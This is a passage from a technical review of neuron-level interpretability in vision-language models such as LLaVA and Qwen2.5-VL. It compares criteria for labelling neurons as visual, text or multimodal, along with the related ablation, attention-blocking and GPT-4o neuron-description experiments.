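Experiments that block or replace part of the computation avoid these problems with labels. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked attention between groups of token positions across nine neighbouring layers at a time, using only questions the model had answered correctly.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023), which has 40 layers, blocking attention from the question tokens to the image tokens around layers 0 to 4 lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average across six kinds of question. Blocking it around layer 10 lowered the probability by about another 21% on four of the six, and by less on the two that required comparing objects or combining conditions. The stages are less distinct than they appear, because attention was blocked across nine layers at a time. The window centred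 on layer 4 reaches layer 8, and the one centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14.

The researchers then separated the image patches that showed the objects in the question from those that didn't. Patches without the objects accounted for most of the early drop, and patches with them for most of the later one. The researchers concluded from this that a general impression of the picture reaches the question before the relevant details. LLaVA-1.5-7B relied less on patches without the objects in the early stage, so the strength of that stage varies even between two sizes of the same model.

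The link from the question to the last position matters mainly in the middle layers. Blocking it lowered the probability by up to about 30% when the question offered a choice between two attributes, such as wood or metal. Blocking the direct link from the picture to the last position had little effect on most tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the last position's vector after each layer with the unembedding vectors, as if the model stopped there. Around the middle of the model, the probability of the correct answer in lower case rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%. In later layers, the capitalised form replaced the lower-case one.

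This helps explain why some neurons in late layers have high contribution scores. If LLaVA answers "Yellow" to a question about a shirt, "yellow" may already be the leading candidate halfway through the layers. A late neuron that only helps capitalise the word would still score highly for "Yellow", even if neurons in much earlier layers identified the colour.

*FlowMM* (2025) measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), averaged over all attention heads. In shallow layers, tokens attended much more strongly to tokens of their own modality than to those of the other. The researchers suggest that shallow layers extract features within each modality, while deeper layers specialise in combining them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large early drop in LLaVA, because the two studies measured different things in different models. A weak attention link can carry information that the answer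 depends on, and averaging can hide a few heads that attend strongly to the picture.

### Replacing what each layer does to image tokens

In 2026, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues tested the layers more directly in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models*. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) and two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT (2024). They averaged the output of each attention and feed-forward matrix in every layer on image tokens from 100 examples. They then replaced the real outputs with these averages, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. They repeated the test from the last layer downwards, and ran both tests on text tokens too.

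The replacement gives each neuron one fixed activation on every image token, whatever the picture shows. It also gives every image token the same attention values, so the question tokens can't get any information specific to the picture from them in those layers. The image tokens stay in the residual stream, where layers outside the replaced range can still use them.

The models often tolerated the replacement in many early and late layers, but accuracy fell sharply once it reached the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the sensitive region was roughly layers 14 to 21 of 36. Replacing outputs on text tokens reduced accuracy at most depths. This doesn't show that text neurons matter at every depth, because text positions also hold visual information and include the position where the model generates its answer.

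The tolerance of late layers agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that information from the picture reaches the question in the lower and middle layers. The early layers are harder to reconcile, because Zhang and colleagues saw their largest drop when they blocked attention from the question to the picture there. They report similar results for LLaVA-NeXT with a 7B Vicuna backbone, which Chowdhury and colleagues also tested.

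The conflict may be partly due to the different interventions. Blocking attention to the picture makes the question's positions spread that attention over the remaining tokens, which can disturb the model in ways unrelated to losing the picture. Replacing outputs with averages keeps their usual overall contribution and removes only what is specific to the picture. The experiments also use different measures, and the probability of the right answer can fall without changing accuracy. A 60% fall from 0.9 leaves 0.36, which may still be higher than the probability of any other answer. Repeating the attention experiment with average values in place of blocked links would show how much of the early drop comes from lost visual information.

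Both experiments support the view that the profiles reflect different stages of processing. In the early layers, image and text tokens still hold largely separate information, which fits the visual and text neurons that Xu and colleagues found there. By the upper layers, the text positions contain the image information the model needs, so more neurons could respond to both kinds of token. The neurons that contribute most directly to the answer are also in these layers. This would make the multimodal neurons that Xu and colleagues found in the upper layers compatible with the late-layer contributors that Pan and colleagues found, although the two groups may not be the same neurons.

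The evidence fits less well with the idea in *MINER* that the modalities converge mainly in the lower layers. Some visual information seems to reach the question early in LLaVA, but the models can often answer without that early transfer.

How much the early layers matter also depends on the task. Chowdhury and colleagues chose which early and late layers to replace for each task, allowing a relative loss of 1% in accuracy on 100 validation questions. For questions about where objects are in a photograph, this cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's computation by 56%, while accuracy on the full test went from 84.8% to 85.0%. For questions about writing in pictures, they could cut computation by only 3%. Early visual neurons may therefore be dispensable for locating objects but necessary for reading text. With so few validation questions, the choice of layers could also be wrong. On science questions, accuracy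 on the full test fell from 75.2% to 65.3%.

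## How the choice of criterion changes a neuron's label

Studies disagree partly because they use different criteria, and two reasonable criteria can give the same neuron different labels. As an invented example, suppose a model's input has 576 image tokens and 100 text tokens, and activations range from 0 to 10. Neuron A has an activation of 1 on 60% of the image tokens and 9 on five text tokens. Neuron B has an activation of 8 on five image tokens and 7 on three text tokens. Both have an activation of zero on every other token.

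### Two neurons under each criterion

Most criteria can use this description as it stands, but the top-sample rule of Xu and colleagues needs many samples. From about 23,000 pictures with descriptions, they take the 50 samples in which a neuron reaches its highest activations. A sample passes the image test if more than four image tokens have an activation above 2, and the text test if more than two text tokens have an activation above 3. Samples that pass only the image test are visual, those that pass only the text test are text, those that pass both are multimodal, and those that pass neither are unknown. The neuron's type is the most common type among its 50 samples.

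The table covers the case where all 50 top samples look like the one described. In cells with two numbers, the first is for image tokens.

| Criterion | Neuron A | Label for A | Neuron B | Label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 0.60, 0.05 | visual | 0.009, 0.03 | leans towards text |
| Modality entropy | 0.27 | selective, visual | 0.53 | weakly selective, text |
| Mean activation | 0.60, 0.45 | visual | 0.07, 0.21 | text |
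| Maximum activation | 1, 9 | text | 8, 7 | visual, narrowly |
| Top-sample rule | 0 and 5 tokens above the thresholds | text | 5 and 3 tokens above the thresholds | multimodal |

Neuron A's shares for the entropy calculation are 0.60/0.65 = 0.92 for images and 0.08 for text, which gives H = 0.27. Neuron B's shares are 0.22 for images and 0.78 for text, which gives H = 0.53, not far below the maximum of 0.69. A minimum firing rate could exclude B, since it fires on only 3% of text tokens and fewer than 1% of image tokens. Depending on the criterion, B is therefore labeled text, visual or multimodal, or is left unlabeled.

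Each of these labels reflects a real property of the neuron. Neuron A fires on a much larger share of the image than of the text, but it responds most strongly to a few words. But small changes would alter some labels. If A fired at 9 on two more text tokens, its text mean would rise to 0.63 and the mean criterion would make it a text neuron. Under the top-sample rule, B would become a text neuron if it lost one image token, or a visual neuron if it lost one text token.

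The mean and maximum criteria label a neuron by comparing its two scores with each other. *MINER* instead ranks each score against other neurons' scores, so it couldn't label A or B without data on the rest of the model.

Neither neuron has a contribution score yet, because that score depends on an output word and on the activation at the last position. Suppose the prompt ends on one of the five text tokens where A fires at 9, and A's output vector has a match of 0.3 with "yellow" and −0.1 with "red". Its contribution scores are 2.7 for "yellow" and −0.9 for "red". If the prompt ends on any other text token, A's activation is zero, so its score for every word is also zero. Even a score of 2.7 wouldn't be enough to determine the label, since Pan and colleagues call a neuron multimodal only if it ranks near the top of the whole model. The prompt also affects which neurons rank at the top. Fu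 and colleagues found almost no overlap in InstructBLIP between the top neurons for a question with a picture and those for the same question in words alone.

### Unequal thresholds and token counts

Xu and colleagues set different thresholds for images and text, so a neuron that responds equally to both can be labeled as only visual or only text. A neuron with an activation of 2.5 on ten image tokens and ten text tokens passes only the image test, while one with an activation of 5 on three of each passes only the text test.

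The label also depends on how many tokens of each type there are. The image test requires at least five tokens, or 0.9% of LLaVA's 576, while the text test requires at least three, or 3% of a 100-token description. Consider a neuron that exceeds both thresholds on a random 1% of tokens, regardless of modality. It would pass the image test in 68% of samples but the text test in only 8%. The table shows how samples would be classified for this neuron and for two others that fire less or more often.

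| Share of tokens above the thresholds | Visual | Text | Multimodal | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 3% | 5% | 29% |
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

Each of the three neurons is as likely to fire on an image token as on a text token, yet one looks unknown, one visual and one multimodal. These percentages show that the rule needs a baseline, but they don't predict what happens in LLaVA, because real neurons don't fire at random and the rule uses only top samples, where firing is usually heavier. Description length also changes the result. With 300 text tokens instead of 100, the 1% neuron would pass the text test in 58% of samples. Expressing both thresholds as shares of tokens would remove part of this effect.

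In LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023), Xu and colleagues found that text samples made up more than 80% of the top 50 samples for 14.2% of neurons. Visual samples passed that threshold for 5.4% of neurons, multimodal samples for 5.5% and unknown samples for 5.7%. No type passed it for the remaining neurons, about 69% of the total. If each neuron instead takes the label of its most common sample type, text neurons are the largest group and the other three groups are similar in size.

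The results differed for InternVL 2.5 8B (2024), with 8.6% of neurons clearly visual, 5.6% text, 3.5% multimodal and 12.8% unknown. Xu and colleagues suggest this model's stronger emphasis on visual data explains the shift towards visual neurons. That may be right, but the rule counts tokens, so any difference in the number of image tokens per picture would also change the shares. Repeating the test with the same proportion of image tokens in both models would help distinguish between the two explanations.

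A neuron's label also depends on how its activations are scaled. In their figures and in the prompts they use to get explanations of neurons from GPT-4o, Xu and colleagues set negative activations to zero and scale the rest so that each neuron's maximum becomes 10. If the thresholds use the same scale, an activation above 2 is more than a fifth of that neuron's maximum, and a neuron with weak activations can get the same label as one with strong activations. If the activations were unscaled, a neuron that never exceeds 2 would always be labeled unknown.

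### Special tokens and the order of the input

*MINER* scores words and special tokens, such as separators, separately. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) leaves out padding and special markers, such as those around an image.

With so few text tokens, counting or excluding special tokens can change a neuron's label. If three of neuron A's five text tokens are special, A no longer passes the text test without them, and its label becomes unknown under the top-sample rule. If one of neuron B's three text tokens is special, excluding it changes B from multimodal to visual. When *MINER* merged special tokens with text, the neurons it selected mattered less to the model than when it kept the two token types separate. This supports treating special tokens differently from words, although it doesn't show which labels are right.

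Image tokens usually come before the question, and tokens in the backbone can attend only to earlier ones, as *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) describes. Image tokens therefore usually can't draw on the question the way question tokens draw on the image, and no choice of threshold can correct this imbalance.

Suppose a neuron fires only when the question asks about a colour and the picture shows a yellow shirt. It could naturally be called multimodal, since it needs both inputs. But it can't fire on the image tokens, because those come before the question, so frequency, mean, maximum and the top-sample rule would all label it a text neuron. If the question came first, the same neuron might fire on the patches that show the shirt and be labelled visual.

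Position can also affect the label directly. In LLaVA, the question starts more than 576 tokens into the sequence, so a neuron that responds to late positions, whatever they contain, would look like a text neuron. Researchers could test for this by running a long passage of text without a picture and checking whether the neuron still fires on the words in the picture's usual positions.

### A few tokens with extreme values

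A few unusual tokens can distort averages and maxima. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very small number of activations in language models can be far larger than others, for example 100,000 times larger. In LLaMA-2 7B (2023), they appear in entries 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Their size stays much the same whatever the input.

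According to *See What You Are Told* (2025), certain image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B have extreme values in the same two entries as the starting token. Tokens like these are called attention sinks because they receive a lot of attention from other tokens even though they seem to carry little relevant content.

Neurons can produce these extreme values in the residual stream. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) examined layer 2 of Llama 3.2 3B while it processed speech. For a fixed set of neurons, the gate input was large and positive on every sink token and negative on the other tokens. The layer's output matrix then carried the resulting strong activations into the residual stream.

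If a LLaVA backbone has neurons like these, their labels will vary widely with the criterion. For example, a neuron might have a raw activation of 300 on two sink tokens in the image and 1 on 20 of the 100 text tokens. Its mean activation is 1.04 on image tokens and 0.20 on text tokens, and its maximum is also higher on image tokens, so it is visual under both criteria. Its firing frequency is 0.003 on image tokens and 0.20 on text tokens, so it is a text neuron by frequency. If 300 becomes 10 on the scale that Xu and colleagues use, an activation of 1 becomes 0.03, and the neuron fails both of their tests and is labeled unknown. Without the two sink tokens, it would be a text neuron under all four criteria.

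A "visual" label based on sink tokens would also reveal little about the picture. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the image tokens that become sinks in the backbone already have a similarity above 0.95 across pictures when they enter it. A neuron that fires on them is therefore responding to almost the same vector whatever the picture shows.

Removing the sinks also requires a criterion for what counts as an extreme value. *Mind the Spike* (2026) compares several such criteria across 25 vision-language models and reports that the apparent relationship between extreme values and attention sinks depends on the criterion. It also separates image tokens that enter the backbone with extreme values from those that acquire them inside it.

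### Activations below zero

Neurons A and B never go below zero, but real gate outputs often do. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) argues that counting only positive activations discards useful information. For each neuron, it compares the whole distribution of activations in one language, $p(v)$, with the distribution in another, $p'(v)$, by measuring how much they overlap:

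$$S=\int \min\big(p(v),\,p'(v)\big)\,dv$$

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. The method selects neurons for which the distributions for one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with those for all the others.

When the method compares image and text tokens instead of languages, neuron A has an overlap of 0.40, because its activation is zero on 40% of image tokens and 95% of text tokens, and the two distributions share no other value. Neuron B has an overlap of 0.97 because its activation is zero on nearly all tokens. A would therefore count as highly selective and B as hardly selective. But the overlap doesn't show which modality A belongs to. With seven languages, the method assigns a neuron to the smaller group of languages, but with two modalities each group has one member, so neither is smaller.

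The method found 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B (2024). Their mean activation was 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in the other six languages, and 70% of them had a negative mean on English. Most of them are therefore distinguished by low activation on English. Similarly, this method could label a backbone neuron visual if it fires on every word but never on an image patch, while a criterion based on firing frequency would label it a text neuron.

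Quiet neurons can still have a function. The researchers used the English neurons to switch the language of the model's output. When they switched from English to another language, using the neurons with a negative mean on English gave the intended language in 75% of outputs, compared with 15% for those with a positive mean. When they switched from another language to English, the figures were 71% and 96%.

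The same study compared two definitions of "activation", the gate's output and the product of gate and input. In Llama-3.1-8B, gate outputs were positive about 25% of the time on average, ranging from 16% to 48% across layers, while the products were positive 50% of the time in every layer. The entropy method chose much less language-specific neurons when applied to products. On Wikipedia text, altering the neurons chosen using gate outputs harmed the intended language 22.8 times as much as other languages, compared with 4.5 times for those chosen using products.

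The researchers attribute this to the sign of the product being balanced in every language, which leaves little difference between languages for the entropy method to detect. However, the 50% is an average over many neurons, and individual neurons could still have rates well above or below it. The loss of specificity is clear, but the reason for it is less certain.

### What the pictures and texts contain

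Xu and colleagues used only COCO photographs, paired with detailed descriptions from LLaVA's training data. The match between each description and its photograph affects which neurons look multimodal.

A neuron that recognises doughnuts in both pictures and words would normally count as multimodal. The description of a doughnut picture almost always mentions doughnuts, so the neuron's top samples pass both tests. If the researchers shuffled the descriptions, a picture of doughnuts might appear next to a text about a railway station. The top samples would then contain doughnuts in the picture or in the text, but rarely in both. Most would be visual or text samples, and the neuron would lose its multimodal label although it hadn't changed.

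Matched descriptions can also make a purely visual neuron look multimodal, because attention brings the picture's content to the matching word. Running both matched and shuffled pairs would help distinguish the two types, since a neuron that responds to the word itself should still fire on "doughnuts" beside a picture of a railway station, while one that depends on the picture should not.

COCO captions also leave out much of what a language model can process, such as program code and mathematical proofs. A neuron that responds mainly to code would still have 50 top samples, because every neuron has some highest activations, but these might be weak responses to punctuation. If activations are scaled to the neuron's maximum on captions, those weak responses become 10s and the neuron may get a confident label. They would stay near zero, and the neuron would be labelled unknown, if the maximum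 came from a wider collection that includes code. The 5.7% of LLaVA neurons classed as clearly unknown is therefore a result for captions, and the share could be quite different on other material.

Changing the data can replace most of the selected neurons even when the method stays the same. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.5% of neurons most specific to each emotion, separately for speech in eight languages. It compared the sets using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of neurons two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Most values were below 0.10, which means that two sets of equal size shared less than about 18% of their neurons.

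The scores behind these sets agreed more than the low overlap might suggest, since a small change in a neuron's rank can move it across a strict cut-off. The rank correlation between languages was mostly 0.10 to 0.25 in two of the four models and reached about 0.6 in another. The overlap is also well above the 0.5% expected by chance for two random sets of this size.

### How far selectors agree in practice

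The fairest comparison of criteria would change only the formula. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues came close to this in their study of culture. They asked three vision-language models English multiple-choice questions about pictures from 25 cultural groups and measured how often each neuron's gate output was above zero for each group. They then applied four formulas to the same firing rates.

The frequency method selects the neurons that fire most often for a given culture. The researchers' version of the entropy method first finds neurons whose firing is unevenly spread across cultures, then picks those that fire most often for the given culture. The mean-difference method ranks neurons by how far their firing rate for a culture is from their average rate, in either direction. Contrastive Activation Margin, the researchers' own method, uses the gap between a neuron's highest and second-highest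 firing rates, and assigns the neuron only to the culture with the highest rate.

For each method, they set the selected 1% of neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the change in percentage points for the culture used to select the neurons, followed by the average change for other cultures. Random neurons have one figure because they were not selected using any culture.

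| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | Pangea-7B (2025) | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | +0.96, +1.07 | +1.00, +0.89 | −2.50, −2.74 |
| Entropy | +0.56, +0.61 | −0.74, −0.37 | −4.43, −4.44 |
| Mean difference | −4.64, −1.31 | −4.20, −1.34 | −1.46, −0.53 |
| Margin | −5.52, −0.64 | −4.33, −0.72 | −1.39, −0.63 |
| Random | −0.19 | +1.02 | −0.50 |

In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, only the mean-difference and margin methods found neurons that clearly mattered more for their own culture. In LLaVA, the entropy method found neurons that mattered more overall but equally for all cultures. This may be because the method's last step favours neurons that fire often, so it may choose many of the same ones for every culture.

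Accuracy alone doesn't show the full effect of these neurons. Switching off the frequency-selected neurons in Qwen2.5-VL raised accuracy by about one point but changed 17% of the model's answers, whether or not the questions came from the culture used to select the neurons. The effect was therefore not specific to one culture.

These results don't carry over directly to image and text tokens. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues counted image and text tokens together, so the larger number of image tokens probably dominated the firing rates. Two of the methods also become nearly the same when there are only two categories. A neuron's distance from its average rate is then

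$$\left|f_{\text{img}}-\frac{f_{\text{img}}+f_{\text{txt}}}{2}\right|=\frac{|f_{\text{img}}-f_{\text{txt}}|}{2}$$

This distance is half the margin, so both methods rank neurons in the same order. The distance is also the same for text and images, so the mean-difference method would select the same neurons for both modalities. The margin method avoids this by assigning each neuron to the modality with the higher rate. Neuron A has a margin of 0.55 and would be labeled visual, while neuron B has a margin of 0.02 and would probably not be selected.

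Zhao, Choenni and colleagues don't report how many neurons the methods have in common, but the methods' different layer profiles suggest that the sets differ considerably. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) applied the same four methods to emotions in speech. They again found that the mean-difference and margin methods were the most specific, and they called the identification of emotion-sensitive neurons "highly method-dependent". In Audio Flamingo 3 (2025), switching off the frequency-selected neurons lowered accuracy by about 35 points on every emotion. Switching off the margin-selected neurons lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on the intended emotion and raised it slightly on the others. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman don't report the overlap between methods either.

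The overlap between two methods has been counted for language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The entropy method selected 4,587 neurons and the distribution method selected 2,972, with 989 in both sets (22% of the first and 33% of the second). Two random sets of these sizes would share about 30 neurons, so the overlap is far greater than chance, but most of the neurons selected by each method were not selected by the other.

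The neurons that both methods chose were the most language-specific. Altering them harmed the intended language 203 times as much as the other languages on average. The ratio was 75 for neurons that only the distribution method chose and 5 for those that only the entropy method chose. Agreement between criteria may therefore be a useful sign that a label is reliable.

However, the test favours the distribution method. It replaces each neuron's activation with its average in the other languages, and the distribution method selects neurons that differ from that average. Setting activations to zero instead can change which criterion looks better. For English, altering the distribution method's neurons increased the model's loss on English text by 1.47 when activations were replaced with the average, but by only 0.01 when they were set to zero. For Japanese, zeroing the entropy method's neurons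 did about twice as much harm as zeroing the distribution method's.

No published study appears to have applied several criteria to the same neurons and reported how often the visual, text and multimodal labels agree. *MINER* comes closest. It scores neurons for each modality in five ways but compares the scores only by the model's performance after masking. Researchers could easily collect the data for a fuller comparison by running LLaVA-1.5 once on a set of pictures and texts, labelling all 352,256 neurons by each criterion and counting how many have each pair of labels.

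Any comparison of two criteria would need to correct for chance agreement. Suppose two unrelated criteria each leave 70% of neurons without a clear type, roughly the share Xu and colleagues found. By chance, both would leave the same 49% of neurons unlabelled, so they would agree on at least that share.

### What makes proportions comparable

A figure such as "5% of neurons are visual" can be compared with another paper's only if both papers state what they measured, including whether an activation is the gate's output or the product of gate and input, how negative values were treated, and whether each neuron was scaled separately. Papers also need to report the number of image and text tokens per sample with their thresholds, because "more than four tokens" is a much stricter test for a short input than for a long one.

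Papers also need to report which tokens they counted as text, whether they excluded special tokens and attention sinks, and whether the image came before the text. They also need to report whether the texts in their data described the images, whether the data included text without images, and whether it included more than captions.

Papers should state which set of neurons the percentage is taken from, which for Xu and colleagues is all the neurons in the backbone. Papers should also report whether they fixed the percentage in advance, how many neurons have no clear type and whether one neuron can have several labels.

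Publishing each neuron's measurements would be more useful than publishing any single set of labels. The firing rate, mean and maximum on image and text tokens are six numbers per neuron, or about 2.1 million for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Other researchers could then apply their own cut-offs and see which neurons change type.

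## Whether the labels predict meaning and function

A neuron's type describes which tokens make it fire, but not what it responds to within those tokens (its meaning) or what the model can't do without it (its function). A visual neuron might detect lamps, brightness, or nothing a person could name, and the model might or might not need it to answer questions about pictures.

### Describing neurons with GPT-4o

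To study meaning, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, describe each neuron in one sentence, and checked how well each description predicted its neuron's activations. Bills and colleagues had used the same method on text-only models in 2023.

GPT-4o first receives five of the 20 samples that activate the neuron most, those ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. Each text token comes with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and in each picture the patches with higher activations show through more clearly. GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to indoor settings or rooms when given plain photographs, but to lamps when given photographs with this highlighting.

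The researchers then use the description to predict activations on five other samples from the top 20. For text, GPT-4o reads the description and guesses a number from 0 to 10 for each token. GPT-4o couldn't locate objects in images precisely enough to score patches this way, so the researchers used Grounded SAM 2, a program that outlines whatever a phrase describes. Patches inside the outline get a 1 and all others get a 0.

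The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $x_i$ and the real ones $y_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Visual neurons get a score for image tokens only, and text neurons for text tokens only. A multimodal neuron's score is the average of its image-token and text-token scores.

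The table gives averages for 800 neurons of each type, all with a clear label. For the last column, GPT-4o wrote its descriptions from five random samples from the whole collection of about 23,000.

| Model | Type | Described from top samples | Described from random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| | text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| | multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |
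| InternVL 2.5 8B (2024) | visual | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| | text | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| | multimodal | 0.185 | 0.154 |

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.240 means the predictions account for about 6% of the variation in the real activations, and a correlation of 0.160 means they account for less than 3%.

The random samples make the result for visual neurons look weaker still. Most random samples barely activate a neuron, so descriptions based on them should be much worse, yet they score 0.140, against 0.160 for descriptions based on the top samples. Much of the score may come from something other than the neuron's particular meaning. For example, if many visual neurons fire more on the main objects in a photograph than on the background, any description that names a common object will partly predict their activations. Scoring each neuron with another neuron's description would show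 how much of the score is not specific to the neuron. Text neurons gain more from the top samples (0.091 in LLaVA), so their descriptions probably capture more of what is specific to each neuron.

The test can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad, because it uses only samples that activate the neuron strongly. If a neuron fires on desk lamps but not on street lamps, the description "lamps" could still score well, since pictures of street lamps would never appear in its test.

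The published examples look more favourable than the averages. Xu and colleagues show three visual neurons, described as responding to gatherings of people, to roads and paths, and to cakes and desserts. The neurons' scores on individual pictures range from 0.31 to 0.66, about two to four times the average for visual neurons.

### Why image and text scores are not comparable

The gap between 0.160 and 0.240 doesn't show that text neurons have clearer meanings, because the predictions come from different programs and use different scales. GPT-4o can give a word any whole number from 0 to 10, while the outline can give a patch only 0 or 1.

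Suppose a picture has 576 patches and a lamp covers 20 of them. A neuron that detects lamps fires equally strongly on the four patches showing the bulb and nowhere else. The description "lamps" is right, and Grounded SAM 2 outlines the lamp perfectly, but the correlation is only 0.44 because the prediction marks 16 patches where the neuron doesn't fire. Image tokens can also hold information about other parts of the picture, so a neuron may respond to the lamp at patches that don't show it.

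Outlines work better for objects than for scenes. For the neuron described as responding to gatherings of people, it is unclear whether the right outline would cover the people, the table between them or the whole picture. Some text neurons' activations are much easier to predict. One fires on the first word of each sentence, and GPT-4o can find those words without understanding the text.

The score for multimodal neurons averages results from both methods, so 0.235 could come from 0.16 on images and 0.31 on text, or from 0.235 on each. Separate scores would let readers compare multimodal neurons with visual neurons on images and with text neurons on text.

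### Neurons with one concept and neurons with several

Xu and colleagues looked at the 50 strongest samples and found that every type includes both neurons that respond to one concept and polysemantic neurons.

| Type | Responds to one concept | Responds to several |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | lamps | people in some pictures, a bracket in others |
| Text | the beginning of a sentence or paragraph | "There are" and "The table", but also "laptop", "monitor" and "mouse" |
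| Multimodal | aeroplanes and airports | doughnuts and carrots |

A neuron's type therefore doesn't determine whether it has a single meaning. The type might still make a single meaning more likely, but the researchers don't report how many neurons of each type are polysemantic. Such a count would also depend on judgement. They point out that "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or one, aviation. By the same reasoning, doughnuts and carrots could be one concept, food.

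A multimodal neuron could also mean different things in pictures and text. The researchers write that the two meanings usually match, and the doughnut and aeroplane neurons are convincing examples. A less clear example is a neuron that fires on patches showing zebras and on words such as "walking", "running" and "standing", which the researchers interpret as a shared response to what the animals are doing. But a neuron that detects animals in pictures and verbs in text would produce the same pattern. Testing the neuron on pictures of animals lying still, or of moving cars, would help separate the two explanations.

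The scores provide some indirect evidence for shared meanings. GPT-4o writes one description for both modalities, so if it usually fitted the text but not the picture, the average should be roughly half the score of text neurons, or 0.12. The actual average is 0.235, about twice that. But descriptions from random samples reach 0.175, so much of the 0.235 may not reflect a shared concept.

Asking for a single description of the patches and words also encourages GPT-4o to find something in common. Describing them separately and then comparing the two descriptions would be more informative. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) does this for sparse-autoencoder features. It writes a vision summary and a language summary for each multimodal feature, scores how consistent they are, and reports the share of features that score above zero. Even a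 slight similarity passes that threshold, but the procedure would work equally well for neurons.

Even with a perfect match, attention could have carried the picture's content to the matching word, so researchers would still need to run the same words without the picture.

### Removing the "unknown" neurons

Xu and colleagues tested function only for unknown neurons, which they suggested may be redundant. They removed these neurons from LLaVA-1.5 7B, asked the model 1,000 questions about COCO photographs and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The full model scored 65.6%.

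| Share of top samples that are unknown | Neurons removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | 3.2% | 64.1% | 62.9% |
| at least 80% | 6.4% | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| at least 70% | 10.2% | 60.3% | 55.9% |
| at least 60% | 14.6% | 58.9% | 54.3% |

Unknown neurons matter less than random ones, but they still contribute to performance. Removing unknown neurons that make up 14.6% of all neurons lowers the score by 6.7 points, compared with 11.3 for a random selection. The ratio between the two losses is between 0.54 and 0.59 in every row. Even removing the neurons most clearly labelled unknown therefore causes more than half the loss of removing random ones, although the small losses in the first row are uncertain with 1,000 questions.

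The "unknown" label may mostly reflect small activations, which change less when set to zero. Comparing unknown neurons with others of similar activation size would show whether the label predicts anything beyond activation size. The questions were also all about photographs, so the experiment can't show what unknown neurons do for other material, such as program code.

The random baseline may also be unreliable. Lu and colleagues made the same model collapse by switching off five neurons, and caption quality had already declined with the first four. A random 14.6% of neurons has a 55% chance of including at least one of those five. Some random draws could therefore do much more damage than others, so a reliable baseline would need several draws.

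### The test that would establish a type

To show that visual and text neurons have different functions, researchers would have to remove each group separately and test the model on questions about pictures and questions in words alone. Removing visual neurons should mainly impair performance on the picture questions, and removing text neurons should mainly impair performance on the text-only questions.

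One half of this is not enough. If removing visual neurons lowers accuracy on pictures by 20 points and on text by 5, the picture questions may simply be more sensitive to any damage. A strict reversal is also too much to expect, because the model needs words to understand a question about a picture and to answer it. A fairer version compares the two groups of neurons on the same task. With $D$ for the loss of accuracy, the labels predict that

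$$D(\text{visual},\text{pictures})>D(\text{text},\text{pictures})$$

$$D(\text{text},\text{words})>D(\text{visual},\text{words})$$

Task difficulty is the same on both sides of each comparison here. The two groups of neurons should also be equal in size, with similar activations and a similar spread across layers. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from any of these factors.

Removing multimodal neurons should harm both visual and text tasks, but so would removing neurons the model needs to produce any text. A better test is to remove the neurons for a single concept. Without its doughnut neurons, the model should struggle with doughnuts in pictures and in text but still recognise lamps in both.

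No published study appears to have run the two-way test on neurons sorted by token type. The masking experiments in *MINER* included a text-only exam, but they generally switched off the neurons for all modalities at once.

Fu and colleagues come closest, although they edited neurons instead of removing them and sorted them by contribution score. Their method learns a small change to the output vectors of the selected neurons so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. They edited one group first and then the other, and reported results after each step, so the first-step results show the effect of editing each group alone.

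| Model | Neurons edited | New answer to text-only questions | New answer to questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | text | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| | visual | 63.9% | 88.5% |
| InstructBLIP 7B (2023) | text | 88.7% | 60.7% |
| | visual | 86.7% | 84.0% |

On questions with a picture, the visual neurons have a large advantage in both models. On text-only questions, the text neurons are ahead by only two points, so the second prediction barely holds.

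Even the advantage on pictures may come from the training questions rather than the choice of neurons. The researchers trained the changes to text neurons on text-only questions and the changes to visual neurons on questions with pictures. Work on making models forget facts suggests that this difference matters. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap with earlier forgetting methods, which don't select neurons by modality. Applied to LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 (2024), those methods suppressed facts better for questions with pictures than for text-only questions. Training the text neurons on picture questions, and the visual neurons on text, would separate the effect of the neurons from that of the training questions.

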